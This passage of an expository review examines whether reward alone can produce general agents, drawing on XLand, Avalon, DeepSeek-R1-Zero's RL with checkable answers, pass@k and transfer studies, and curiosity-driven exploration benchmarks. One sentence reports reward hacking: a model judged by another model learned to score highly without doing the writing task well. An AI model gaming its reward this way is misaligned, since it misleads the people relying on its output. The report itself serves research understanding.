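- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Networks that could look back at particular past moments succeeded.
- **Curriculum.** Choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability strongly improved both its performance and the speed of its learning. One method kept an archive of tasks with high estimated *regret*, the gap between what the agent scored and what it could have scored.
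- **Task variety.** Adaptation depended on the size and complexity of the pool of training tasks.
- **Distillation.** A small teacher guided a larger agent for its first 4 billion steps. This saved much of the costly early training and helped the agent overcome harmful representations formed at the start.

Variety was therefore one ingredient among several. An agent with the wrong kind of memory couldn't make use of it.

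AdA also bears on the information objection. Its learning algorithm predicts rewards, future returns and its own actions a few steps ahead, but it doesn't predict what the agent will see. Signals based on reward were evidently enough for fast adaptation, given a space of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. (AdA can also improve after receiving a demonstration, but it doesn't depend on one.)

### Avalon and a single survival reward

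In XLand the reward changes from game to game. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) keeps the reward the same and changes only the world. The agent gains energy when it eats and loses energy when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. Its reward is the change in energy. A program tests climbing by putting food up a cliff, and bridge-building by putting food across a chasm. The agent resembles the squirrel that Silver and colleagues imagined, which must use many abilities to meet a single need.

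There are sixteen basic tasks and four that combine several skills. Thirty-two people played the 1,000 test worlds in virtual reality, for about 215 hours in total. The table shows some results for IMPALA, a standard RL algorithm, after 500 million steps. A score of 0 matches a random agent and 100 matches the average person.

| Task | IMPALA's score |
|---|---|
| Eat food close by | 73 |
| Avoid a predator | 58 |
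| Climb to food | 33 |
| Hunt moving prey | 13 |
| Build a bridge | 10 |
| Throw | 0 |
| Survive, using many skills | 9 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 23 |

Avalon's worlds required these abilities, but the agents mostly failed to acquire them. This is the gap in *Reward is enough* between what the best possible agent would do and what a real agent learns. Gradually increasing the difficulty was again essential, and without it IMPALA did no better than chance.

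Some learning transferred between tasks. Agents failed to learn climbing, descending or avoiding predators when they trained on any one of these tasks alone, but they made some progress when they trained on many tasks together. Agents that practised only the sixteen basic tasks also did at least as well on the combined tasks as agents that practised all twenty, though both groups did badly.

Avalon's longest runs had one four-hundredth as many steps as XLand's, and its algorithms are now old, so its results don't show that reward-only training would fail at a larger scale. But scale wasn't an obvious remedy, since ten times as much training raised IMPALA's average only from 20 to 23.

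Albrecht and colleagues also tried Dreamer, which learns a world model as well as a policy. After 50 million steps it averaged 20, the same as IMPALA, while PPO, another standard algorithm, averaged 17. If the main obstacle had been that rewards carry too little information, one might have expected Dreamer to do better. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the algorithms also differ in other ways.

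### More varied rules, or a different signal?

XLand's new games combined familiar parts in new ways. The controls, physics, objects and four relations were the same in testing as in training. Albrecht and colleagues criticise XLand for giving agents explicit information about goals in a restricted symbolic language, which severely limits the tasks that can be expressed. AdA had to discover new rules, but in all of them some condition makes objects vanish and others appear. Avalon kept its physics, controls and reward constant. So all three projects tested transfer only within a single simulator, not to a different one. The agents that fell into the gap failed because of one unfamiliar feature of the landscape, which suggests that even this transfer can be fragile.

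One response is to keep rewarding agents but vary the rules much more. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways of giving an agent more experience. Designers can collect more attempts at the same tasks, add tasks under the same rules, or create environments with different rules, such as a maze whose doors now lock behind the agent. By this standard, XLand and Avalon mostly added tasks, while AdA also varied the rules to some extent.

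Their formal argument starts with V(E), the average score an agent gets in environment E after a short time to adapt. Adding tasks to one environment, E₀, improves V(E₀), but a general agent needs a high average V(E) across many environments. They measure the mismatch as

Δ = average of |V(E) − V(E₀)|

Suppose an agent scores 90 in its training maze, and 90, 40 and 20 in three mazes whose doors work differently. The mismatch is (0 + 50 + 70) / 3 = 40.

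The argument is correct, but it establishes very little. It shows that doing well under one set of rules isn't the same as doing well under many, but not how many sets an agent must practise before it can handle an unfamiliar one. The paper contains definitions and examples but no experiment, and AdA's results on task variety are better evidence for the paper's position than anything in it.

The argument also doesn't show that reward is the right signal. Zhang and colleagues allow an environment to return test results and other structured feedback as well as scores, and an agent to learn a world model. An environment could therefore have both more varied rules and richer signals, and researchers would need to vary them separately to find out which matters more. Zhang and colleagues also accept that adding tasks may be enough where the rules stay fixed.

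Developers are already applying the idea to office work and software. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training one agent across environments for handling files, searching for evidence and writing code. DeepMind has moved away from training agents from scratch. Its later agent SIMA 2, which acts in several 3D virtual worlds, uses Google's pretrained model Gemini. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius says that previous attempts to train systems to play multiple games hadn't succeeded. His description fits XLand only if its 700,000 games are counted as a single game.

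## Language models trained on checkable answers

SIMA 2 starts from a model that has already learned from text, as do most systems that developers now train with reward. The usual method is *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which means RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. RLVR has helped produce some of the most capable AI systems, but it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from the reward, because they were first trained to predict an enormous amount of text.

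### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of RLVR. The researchers, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model trained to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on examples of good solutions before starting RL, but the researchers skipped that step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

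In RL terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the next *token* (a word or part of a word) is the action. One attempt at a question can take tens of thousands of actions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but none for the content of its reasoning.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 400. Training goes through four steps:

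1. The model writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose four of them reach 400. The other twelve subtract the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, overlook that this removes the multiples of 10 twice, and reach 300.
2. A program compares each final number with 400. It gives the four right answers a reward of 1 and the twelve wrong ones a reward of 0. (This leaves out the reward for format.)
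3. The program works out each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.
4. An update to the network makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

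The algorithm is called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), and it also limits how far an update can go. For each answer with advantage A, it tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · D

where ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a right answer brings no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

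The size of the push depends on how many of the 16 answers are right:

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

If only one of the 16 answers is correct, training reinforces it very strongly. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some answers were nearly right.

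DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers became much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

This is good evidence for part of the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Nobody rewarded the model for checking its work, but checking led to more right answers, so training made it more common. But DeepSeek-V3's pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. That much text must include many examples of people checking their work, so RL didn't have to create the habit from scratch.

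The gains were also uneven. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it was poor at writing and open-ended questions. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 87.6 after further training that included example conversations and rewards based on human preferences, but its AIME score of 79.8% was barely higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

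### How much one bit can teach

In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning by prediction was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. His reason was that a reward provides a few bits of information now and then, whereas predicting a video provides millions.

The information objection has a precise form for RLVR. If a model passes a task with probability p, learning whether it passed provides on average

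H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is highest at p = 0.5, where the result is as uncertain as a coin toss and provides 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it is only about 0.08 bits, because failure was nearly certain anyway. The length of the attempt makes no difference. A model that writes 50,000 tokens and fails gets the same single mark as one that writes five.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this with prediction in *bits per sample*. Suppose the answer is a single token. A model that learns by prediction sees the right token and gains −log₂ p bits, so it learns most when it was most wrong:

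| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

An untrained model has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing "The sky is" with "blue". Training it to predict the next word corrects it at once, while RL has to wait until the model happens to guess "blue". Once the model's chance of answering correctly is above 0.5, a pass-or-fail result provides more bits of information than seeing the answer does, but Patel points out that this covers only a small part of training. Improving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing power as improving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and RL provides almost no information at any of those levels.

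RL provides less information per token than pretraining, and the gap widens as attempts get longer. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. He puts the figure at less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for RL with long chains of reasoning, and perhaps less than 1 bit per million tokens on the longest tasks.

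DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so the marks total at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, over 8 million times as much.

The update from each answer changes billions of numbers in the network but carries at most one bit from outside, which is the reward. The details of the update come mostly from the answer, which the model wrote itself. *sft v rl* (2025) works through a simplified case and puts the limit for a group of K answers at log₂(K + 1) bits, or about 4 bits for a group of 16.

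Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, once found this reasoning convincing but came to doubt it because models often improve a lot within a few hundred steps of RL, and sometimes within ten. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), Millidge argues that most of the bits in pretraining help a model predict turns of phrase and punctuation, which barely affect whether a solution is correct. A reward provides only one bit, but he describes that bit as "all signal". He made the same argument on a panel in September 2026.

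The best evidence for this reply comes from training a model to predict its own successful answers token by token. This gives far more bits per answer than RL does, from the same sort of text, but according to Millidge it works less well. If the number of bits mattered most, it should work much better.

"All signal" is still an exaggeration. If one of the answers that reached 400 contained two mistakes that cancelled out, it would have the same advantage of 1.73 as a sound answer, and training would reinforce both mistakes. The signal is about the right thing, but Millidge concedes in a footnote that it can vary a great deal from one attempt to the next.

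Millidge also accepts most of the information objection when RL starts from nothing. A few well-targeted bits of information are enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they can't teach it language. This would help explain why agents that learned Atari games from reward alone needed so much more play than a person, who can already see and act. The objection is therefore strong against reward-only training but much weaker when reward is used only in the last stage of training.

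### Does RL add abilities or sharpen them?

If RL needs some successes to learn from, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

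A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, 1 attempt | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| After RL, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Before RL, 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| After RL, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

RL has made this model four times as good on a single attempt. It has also removed a rare way of solving problem B, a loss that only shows up when the model gets many attempts.

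Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models (the same models before RL) with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, code and problems with images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME, base models could solve nearly every problem their RL-trained versions could.

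With that many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The pattern was the same for code, which is harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass all its tests.

They also found that base models gave high probability to the answers RL-trained models wrote, which suggests that the base models could already produce that reasoning. This test covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence. The comparison with distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, is more informative. Distilled models could solve many problems that their base models couldn't solve even with many attempts, a gain that RL training had not produced.

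Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. One of the coding models they tested had only 832 RL steps. ProRL (2025), a project that trained a model with RL for much longer, is the usual evidence that it would. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work of this kind as showing that longer and carefully controlled RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

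*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches an intermediate conclusion. The researchers found 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they gave the base model 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. Much of the benefit of a short period of RL came from better formatting, but longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. The problems were school-level, so the base model's success is less surprising than it would be on hard competition problems.

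Cai and colleagues tried to help models with problems they never solved. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked ten it rarely solved and ten just beyond its reach. The model learned from a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty, then went through ordinary RL. After three rounds, the average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training. Ordinary RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

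This is impressive for so few examples, and it is consistent with how GRPO works. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of 16 failures, but a hint that produces one success gives it something to reinforce. But the result is better evidence for teaching than for reward, because the new ideas came from the teacher. XLand solved a similar problem without a teacher by generating easier tasks, which is not always possible for a fixed set of competition questions. Self-play on games also avoids the problem, because the agent can always play a copy of itself, which it can sometimes beat.

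The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that what a model learns before RL can matter as much as how well it scores. In artificial reasoning tasks, models that first learned basic skills from examples handled unfamiliar problems after RL, while models that first copied entire solutions did not. This supports the reply to Roitblat that new behaviour can come from new combinations of old actions, provided the agent has learned the parts separately.

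Theorists describe RL's dependence on earlier training in terms of *coverage*, the probability that a model already assigns to good answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) discusses this work and proposes using chess to measure how more pretraining changes the gains from RL. Chess requires planning, and a program can check every move.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to be "already able" to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, so the phrase has to mean able within some reasonable number of attempts. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. In practice the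 model has gained an ability, though the change could also be called sharpening because the model could already do each step. Tests that allow 256 attempts at fairly short problems may therefore understate how much RL improves performance on long ones.

### Transfer between five environments

A model can gain an ability in one environment without being able to use it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with language models that act over several turns. They trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family in one environment at a time, then tested them in all five: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

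Learning transferred well within an environment. A model with 7 billion parameters that practised only easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards usually worked best. Agents also came to need fewer turns. In the grid world, a smaller model went from about eleven per task to four.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. These are the changes in the larger model's score, in percentage points:

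| Trained in | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment the agent trained in and 3.4 points in the others, though some pairs of training and test environments did much better. Training with the search engine raised the shop score by 18.5 points, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. But training in the grid world, BabyAI, cut the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list.

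This kind of failure is easy to miss during training, and reward alone doesn't discourage it, because an agent that relies on a convenience of its environment earns as much reward as one that could manage without it. An agent trained on household chores had a related problem with SearchQA. It repeated almost the same query until it ran out of turns, whereas the agent trained on SearchQA had learned to make its queries more specific.

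Learning several environments in sequence worked better. A model trained on the shop and then on the crafting game scored 82.5 on the game, slightly more than a model trained on the game alone, and its shop score fell by only 0.2 points. Models trained in all five environments, one after another, did about as well as those trained on a mixture. RL evidently let them add skills without losing many old ones. This shows that one model can hold five skills, but not that those skills help it learn a sixth.

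The study used small models and few environments, so training in thousands of environments might transfer better. AdA's results suggest that variety helps. But the weak average transfer is evidence against expecting a few rewarded environments to produce a general agent, even when the agent starts from a pretrained model.

### The case for reward before text

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute poor transfer to the text-prediction training that precedes reinforcement learning, rather than to the reward, which is usually blamed. They argue that a model trained on text learns reasoning and knowledge together, and so has trouble applying a method in unfamiliar settings.

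Han and colleagues draw their evidence from *esoteric programming languages*, which people invent mostly for amusement. A model may have seen a sorting program thousands of times in Python but hardly ever in one of these languages. If it understands sorting, it should be able to work out the new version from the language's rules. The researchers found that models' reasoning was fitted too closely to the training data and transferred only to a limited extent.

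They propose reversing the usual order, so that a model would first learn to reason by RL from scratch, on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty, and then apply that skill to language. It would look up facts in a separate memory and work with a small amount of text at a time, so that it had fewer chance patterns to exploit.

This proposal to skip pretraining is the boldest case for reward since *Reward is enough*. The information objection applies to it fully, because an untrained model almost never passes a task and so gets close to zero bits per attempt. Starting with very simple artificial tasks would help, as it did in XLand. But poor transfer after pretraining doesn't show that transfer would be better without pretraining. XLand's agents did learn from reward first, and what they learned stayed within one simulator. Supporting the proposal would require a system trained this way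 that does better than a pretrained one on unfamiliar tasks.

### Open problems and repeatable tasks

Despite its weaknesses, the combination of pretraining and RL had produced major results in mathematics by the end of 2026. The Decoder reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Systems that began by imitating human text have now gone beyond it in mathematics, although Silver and Sutton had argued that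 imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. These results don't show how much RL contributed.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

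Ord predicted that models would keep improving at whatever developers train them on but would gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. Rapid progress in software and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, is consistent with that prediction, even though Ord calculated that longer tasks provide less information per token.

RLVR is limited by its need for a reliable check. Guo and colleagues had no dependable way to score writing by rule, and when they used a second model as the judge, the model in training tended, over longer runs, to learn to get high scores without doing the task well. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once from the same starting point.

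Patel's example is using a computer to shop or book an event. It is easy to check whether the right item has arrived, but progress had been much slower than in coding. A thousand agents can each practise on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites instead. This takes a lot of work, but Patel expects AI to take it over and computer use to improve quickly as a result.

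Other tasks are harder to copy. A company or an election campaign may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with one decision changed. People can learn from such experiences because they need far fewer examples than models do. Patel thinks models will have to learn this way too, from the work they do after release. He suggests that they might practise in simulations they build themselves, or train on what they worked out during a long session, which is a form of self-distillation.

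AI companies are betting that this won't be necessary. They expect enough varied practice on checkable tasks to produce an agent that can learn an unfamiliar job from whatever it reads and sees while doing it, much as AdA learned new rules within minutes. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he doubts it, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models trained on short texts can get worse when they have to handle long ones. That is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and METR's results since then show rapid progress on longer tasks. But those are mostly software tasks that a model can practise many times, so they don't test the part of Patel's argument about companies and elections.

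*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) brought together Millidge, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, in September. Between pretraining and RL, developers now add a stage called *mid-training*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of artificial reasoning. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion, Millidge estimated that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state, leaving RL to make fine adjustments.

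O'Neill said that RL changes a network very little, so it preserves old abilities but can't add much knowledge. Schulman said that RL-trained models reuse the same themes and character names in their stories, which resembles the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured in mathematics. But Schulman also noted that training on checkable tasks had improved models at tasks that are harder to check, which nobody had a strong reason to expect.

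The 80% figure is a rough estimate, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were right, because developers can produce artificial reasoning with an earlier model that has already been through RL. Guo and colleagues, for example, used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to train smaller models. The new model then learns by prediction what the earlier model learned partly by reward.

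## Curiosity and skill learning before any reward is given

Language models start from text that people have already written. A robot learning to use its legs has no such data, so it has to produce its own experience to learn anything before the first task reward. Researchers usually encourage this with an intrinsic reward for novelty or variety. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which has the same design as Tolman's experiment with rats that explored a maze before they were given food there.

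### The benchmark

URLB has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. The walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip. The quadruped moves in three dimensions and has to stand, walk, run and jump. The Jaco arm, which has six joints and a three-fingered gripper, has to reach four targets.

For each body and each method, the test goes as follows:

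1. The agent moves around for up to 2 million steps with only its intrinsic reward.
2. The researchers save copies of it after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps.
3. Each copy practises one task for 100,000 steps, now with task reward.
4. Its score becomes a percentage of what an agent reaches after 2 million rewarded steps on that task.

A method solves the benchmark if it scores close to 100%, which means nearly matching the fully rewarded agent with a twentieth of the rewarded practice. All eight methods use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward. Laskin and colleagues ran everything twice, once with numerical readings of the body's position and movement and once with camera images.

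### Four intrinsic rewards

In these formulas, x stands for the features the agent extracts from an observation, a for its action, and g for a network that makes predictions.

**Prediction error.** The agent predicts its next observation and earns the square of its mistake:

r = ‖g(xₜ, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖²

The reasoning is that places the agent can't predict are probably places it hasn't been.

**Disagreement.** Five networks make the same prediction, and the agent earns the variance among them:

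r = Var{ g₁(xₜ, aₜ), …, g₅(xₜ, aₜ) }

**Random network distillation (RND).** A second network, f, has random weights that never change, and g learns to imitate its output:

r = ‖g(xₜ, aₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but g can match it only on observations similar to those it was trained on, so g's error measures how unfamiliar an observation is.

**Skill discovery.** In DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", the agent draws one of 16 skill numbers, w, at random and acts on it for a while. Another network, the discriminator q, tries to tell from the observations which number the agent drew. The reward is

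r = log q(w | x) + log 16

This increases the *mutual information* between skills and observations, H(w) − H(w | x), which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the skill w. The reward is 0 when the discriminator gives each of the 16 skills a probability of 1/16, and log 16, or about 2.77, when it gives the correct skill a probability of 1.

The other four methods reward the agent for spreading out over many different states, and two of them combine this with skills.

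### The noisy television

Using prediction error as a reward has a well-known flaw, which is that random events stay rewarding because the agent can't learn to predict them. Suppose the reward is the squared error, and an agent can either watch a television that randomly shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1), or visit a room that never changes. If the agent's error about the room starts at 1 and halves with each visit, its visits earn rewards of 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on, which never add up to more than about 1.33.

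The best possible prediction for the television is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent receives the squared error, 0.25, as reward for every step it watches. After six steps the total is 1.5, more than the agent can ever get from the room. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore keep watching the television and learn nothing.

Rewarding disagreement avoids the trap. Suppose the five networks begin by predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which has a variance of 0.08. With practice they all approach 0.5. Their predictions are still wrong every time, but the variance goes to zero, and so does the reward.

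RND is a less clear case. With only two possible screens, g soon learns to imitate f on both and the reward disappears. But if the television showed fresh static at every step, every picture would be new. Laskin and colleagues list RND among the methods that the problem can affect. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) notes that another remedy is to reward improvement in predictions instead of prediction error. The agent then gets no reward for watching the television, because its predictions about it never improve.

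URLB's tasks involve a body and little else, with nothing like a television to watch, so its scores don't test any of these remedies.

### Where exploration helped

None of the eight methods solved the benchmark. The best reached 40% to 70% of the fully rewarded agent's score. These are some raw scores from the tables in *URLB*, for agents that learned from numerical readings and explored for the full 2 million steps:

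| Task | No exploration | Prediction error | Disagreement | RND | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, walk | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 406 |
| Quadruped, stand | 392 | 329 | 840 | 804 | 706 |
| Walker, run | 325 | 388 | 444 | 439 | 242 |
| Walker, flip | 538 | 514 | 491 | 515 | 381 |
| Arm, top left | 116 | 119 | 117 | 111 | 11 |

The gains on the quadruped are large, but on the walker's flip task, all eight methods did worse than no exploration. One plausible reason is that the quadruped is harder to control. An untrained agent can make fair progress on the walker in 100,000 steps, so a head start helps less.

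In nine of eighteen comparisons, performance stayed flat or fell as the unrewarded stage got longer. For example, RND's score on the walker's flip task fell from 685 after 500,000 steps of exploration to 515 after 2 million. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of these methods. It also gives reason to doubt that unrewarded experience accumulates as it seemed to in Tolman's rats.

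Most methods lost another 20% to 50% when they had to learn from images. But exploration was worth more relative to starting from nothing. On the walker's walk, for example, Disagreement scored 424 and an untrained agent 141. Laskin and colleagues conclude that an important part of the benefit lies in learning to make sense of images. (They also name two of the spreading-out methods, APT and ProtoRL, as the leaders on numerical readings. Their own tables disagree, since Disagreement beat each of them on eleven of the twelve tasks.)

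The skill methods did worst as a group, possibly because of their reward formula. The reward depends only on how well the discriminator can recognise a skill, so a robot that twitches one leg can earn the same maximum of 2.77 per step as one that crosses the room. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the easiest skills to recognise are different ways of lying on the ground. Earlier tests hid this weakness because they ended an attempt whenever the robot fell over, which effectively penalised falling and so gave the agent information about the task.

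### Keeping the world model and discarding the rest

The best results on URLB came from changing what the agent keeps after exploring. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) used a version of Dreamer, the agent that Albrecht and colleagues also tried in Avalon. Dreamer has a world model, an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward.

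During exploration, the critic learns to estimate future curiosity rewards, and those estimates are useless once the reward is for walking. Rajeswar and colleagues found that keeping the critic made results systematically worse. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the actor helped the walker slightly and the quadruped a lot, but it harmed the arm. The arm earns reward only near its target, and an actor trained to explore often moved it far from its starting position, beyond any target.

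They measured performance from images, averaged over the twelve tasks:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, no exploration | 28% |
| Disagreement, the best of the original methods | 39% |
| Dreamer after exploring by disagreement | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' full method | 94% |

The increase from 28% to 77% is the strongest evidence in this literature that unrewarded experience is useful, because both agents have a world model and the same amount of rewarded practice. The full method uses a different curiosity signal, keeps only the parts that help, and plans with the world model.

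The 39% is measured against a different rewarded agent from the other percentages, but the raw scores show the same pattern. On the quadruped walking task, Disagreement scored 145 and the full method 816, compared with 947 for Dreamer trained with 2 million rewarded steps. On the walker flipping task, the full method beat that Dreamer agent by 938 to 778. It remained well short on running, scoring 642 to Dreamer's 904 with the quadruped.

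After two million steps, the agents still hadn't learned a complete model of these simple worlds. In one test, they already knew how to predict the task reward and only had to plan with what they had learned. They generally performed poorly until they had practised the task, and the more their world model changed during practice, the more they tended to improve.

### What exploration can guarantee

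In a small enough environment, an agent can explore thoroughly enough to find a good policy for any reward function it is later given. Chi Jin and colleagues set out the theory in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The agent first explores without reward. It then receives a reward function and, without exploring further, must produce a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

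The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state in turn, the agent learns a policy for getting there.
2. It uses a mixture of these policies to collect experience from everywhere it can reach.
3. It estimates from this experience how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. When the reward arrives, it plans with these estimates.

A simplified calculation shows why this works for every reward at once. Suppose the estimates are good enough that, at any step, the chance of the model and the real world going different ways is at most δ. Over H steps, the chance that they ever part is at most Hδ. If each step is worth at most 1 point, parting costs at most H points, so the model misjudges any policy by at most H²δ. Choosing the best policy in the model then loses at most 2H²δ. With H at 10 and δ at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 points out of a possible 10. The reward function appears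 nowhere in this calculation, apart from its limit of 1 point per step. (In practice the estimates can be poor for states that the agent can hardly ever reach, since those contribute little to any policy's return.)

The price is the number of attempts, which grows in proportion to

S²A / ε²

multiplied by a power of H. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can escape the S². For a single reward known in advance, the number grows with S instead. The extra factor is there because the agent has to learn the odds of S possible next states for every state and action, without knowing which of them will matter.

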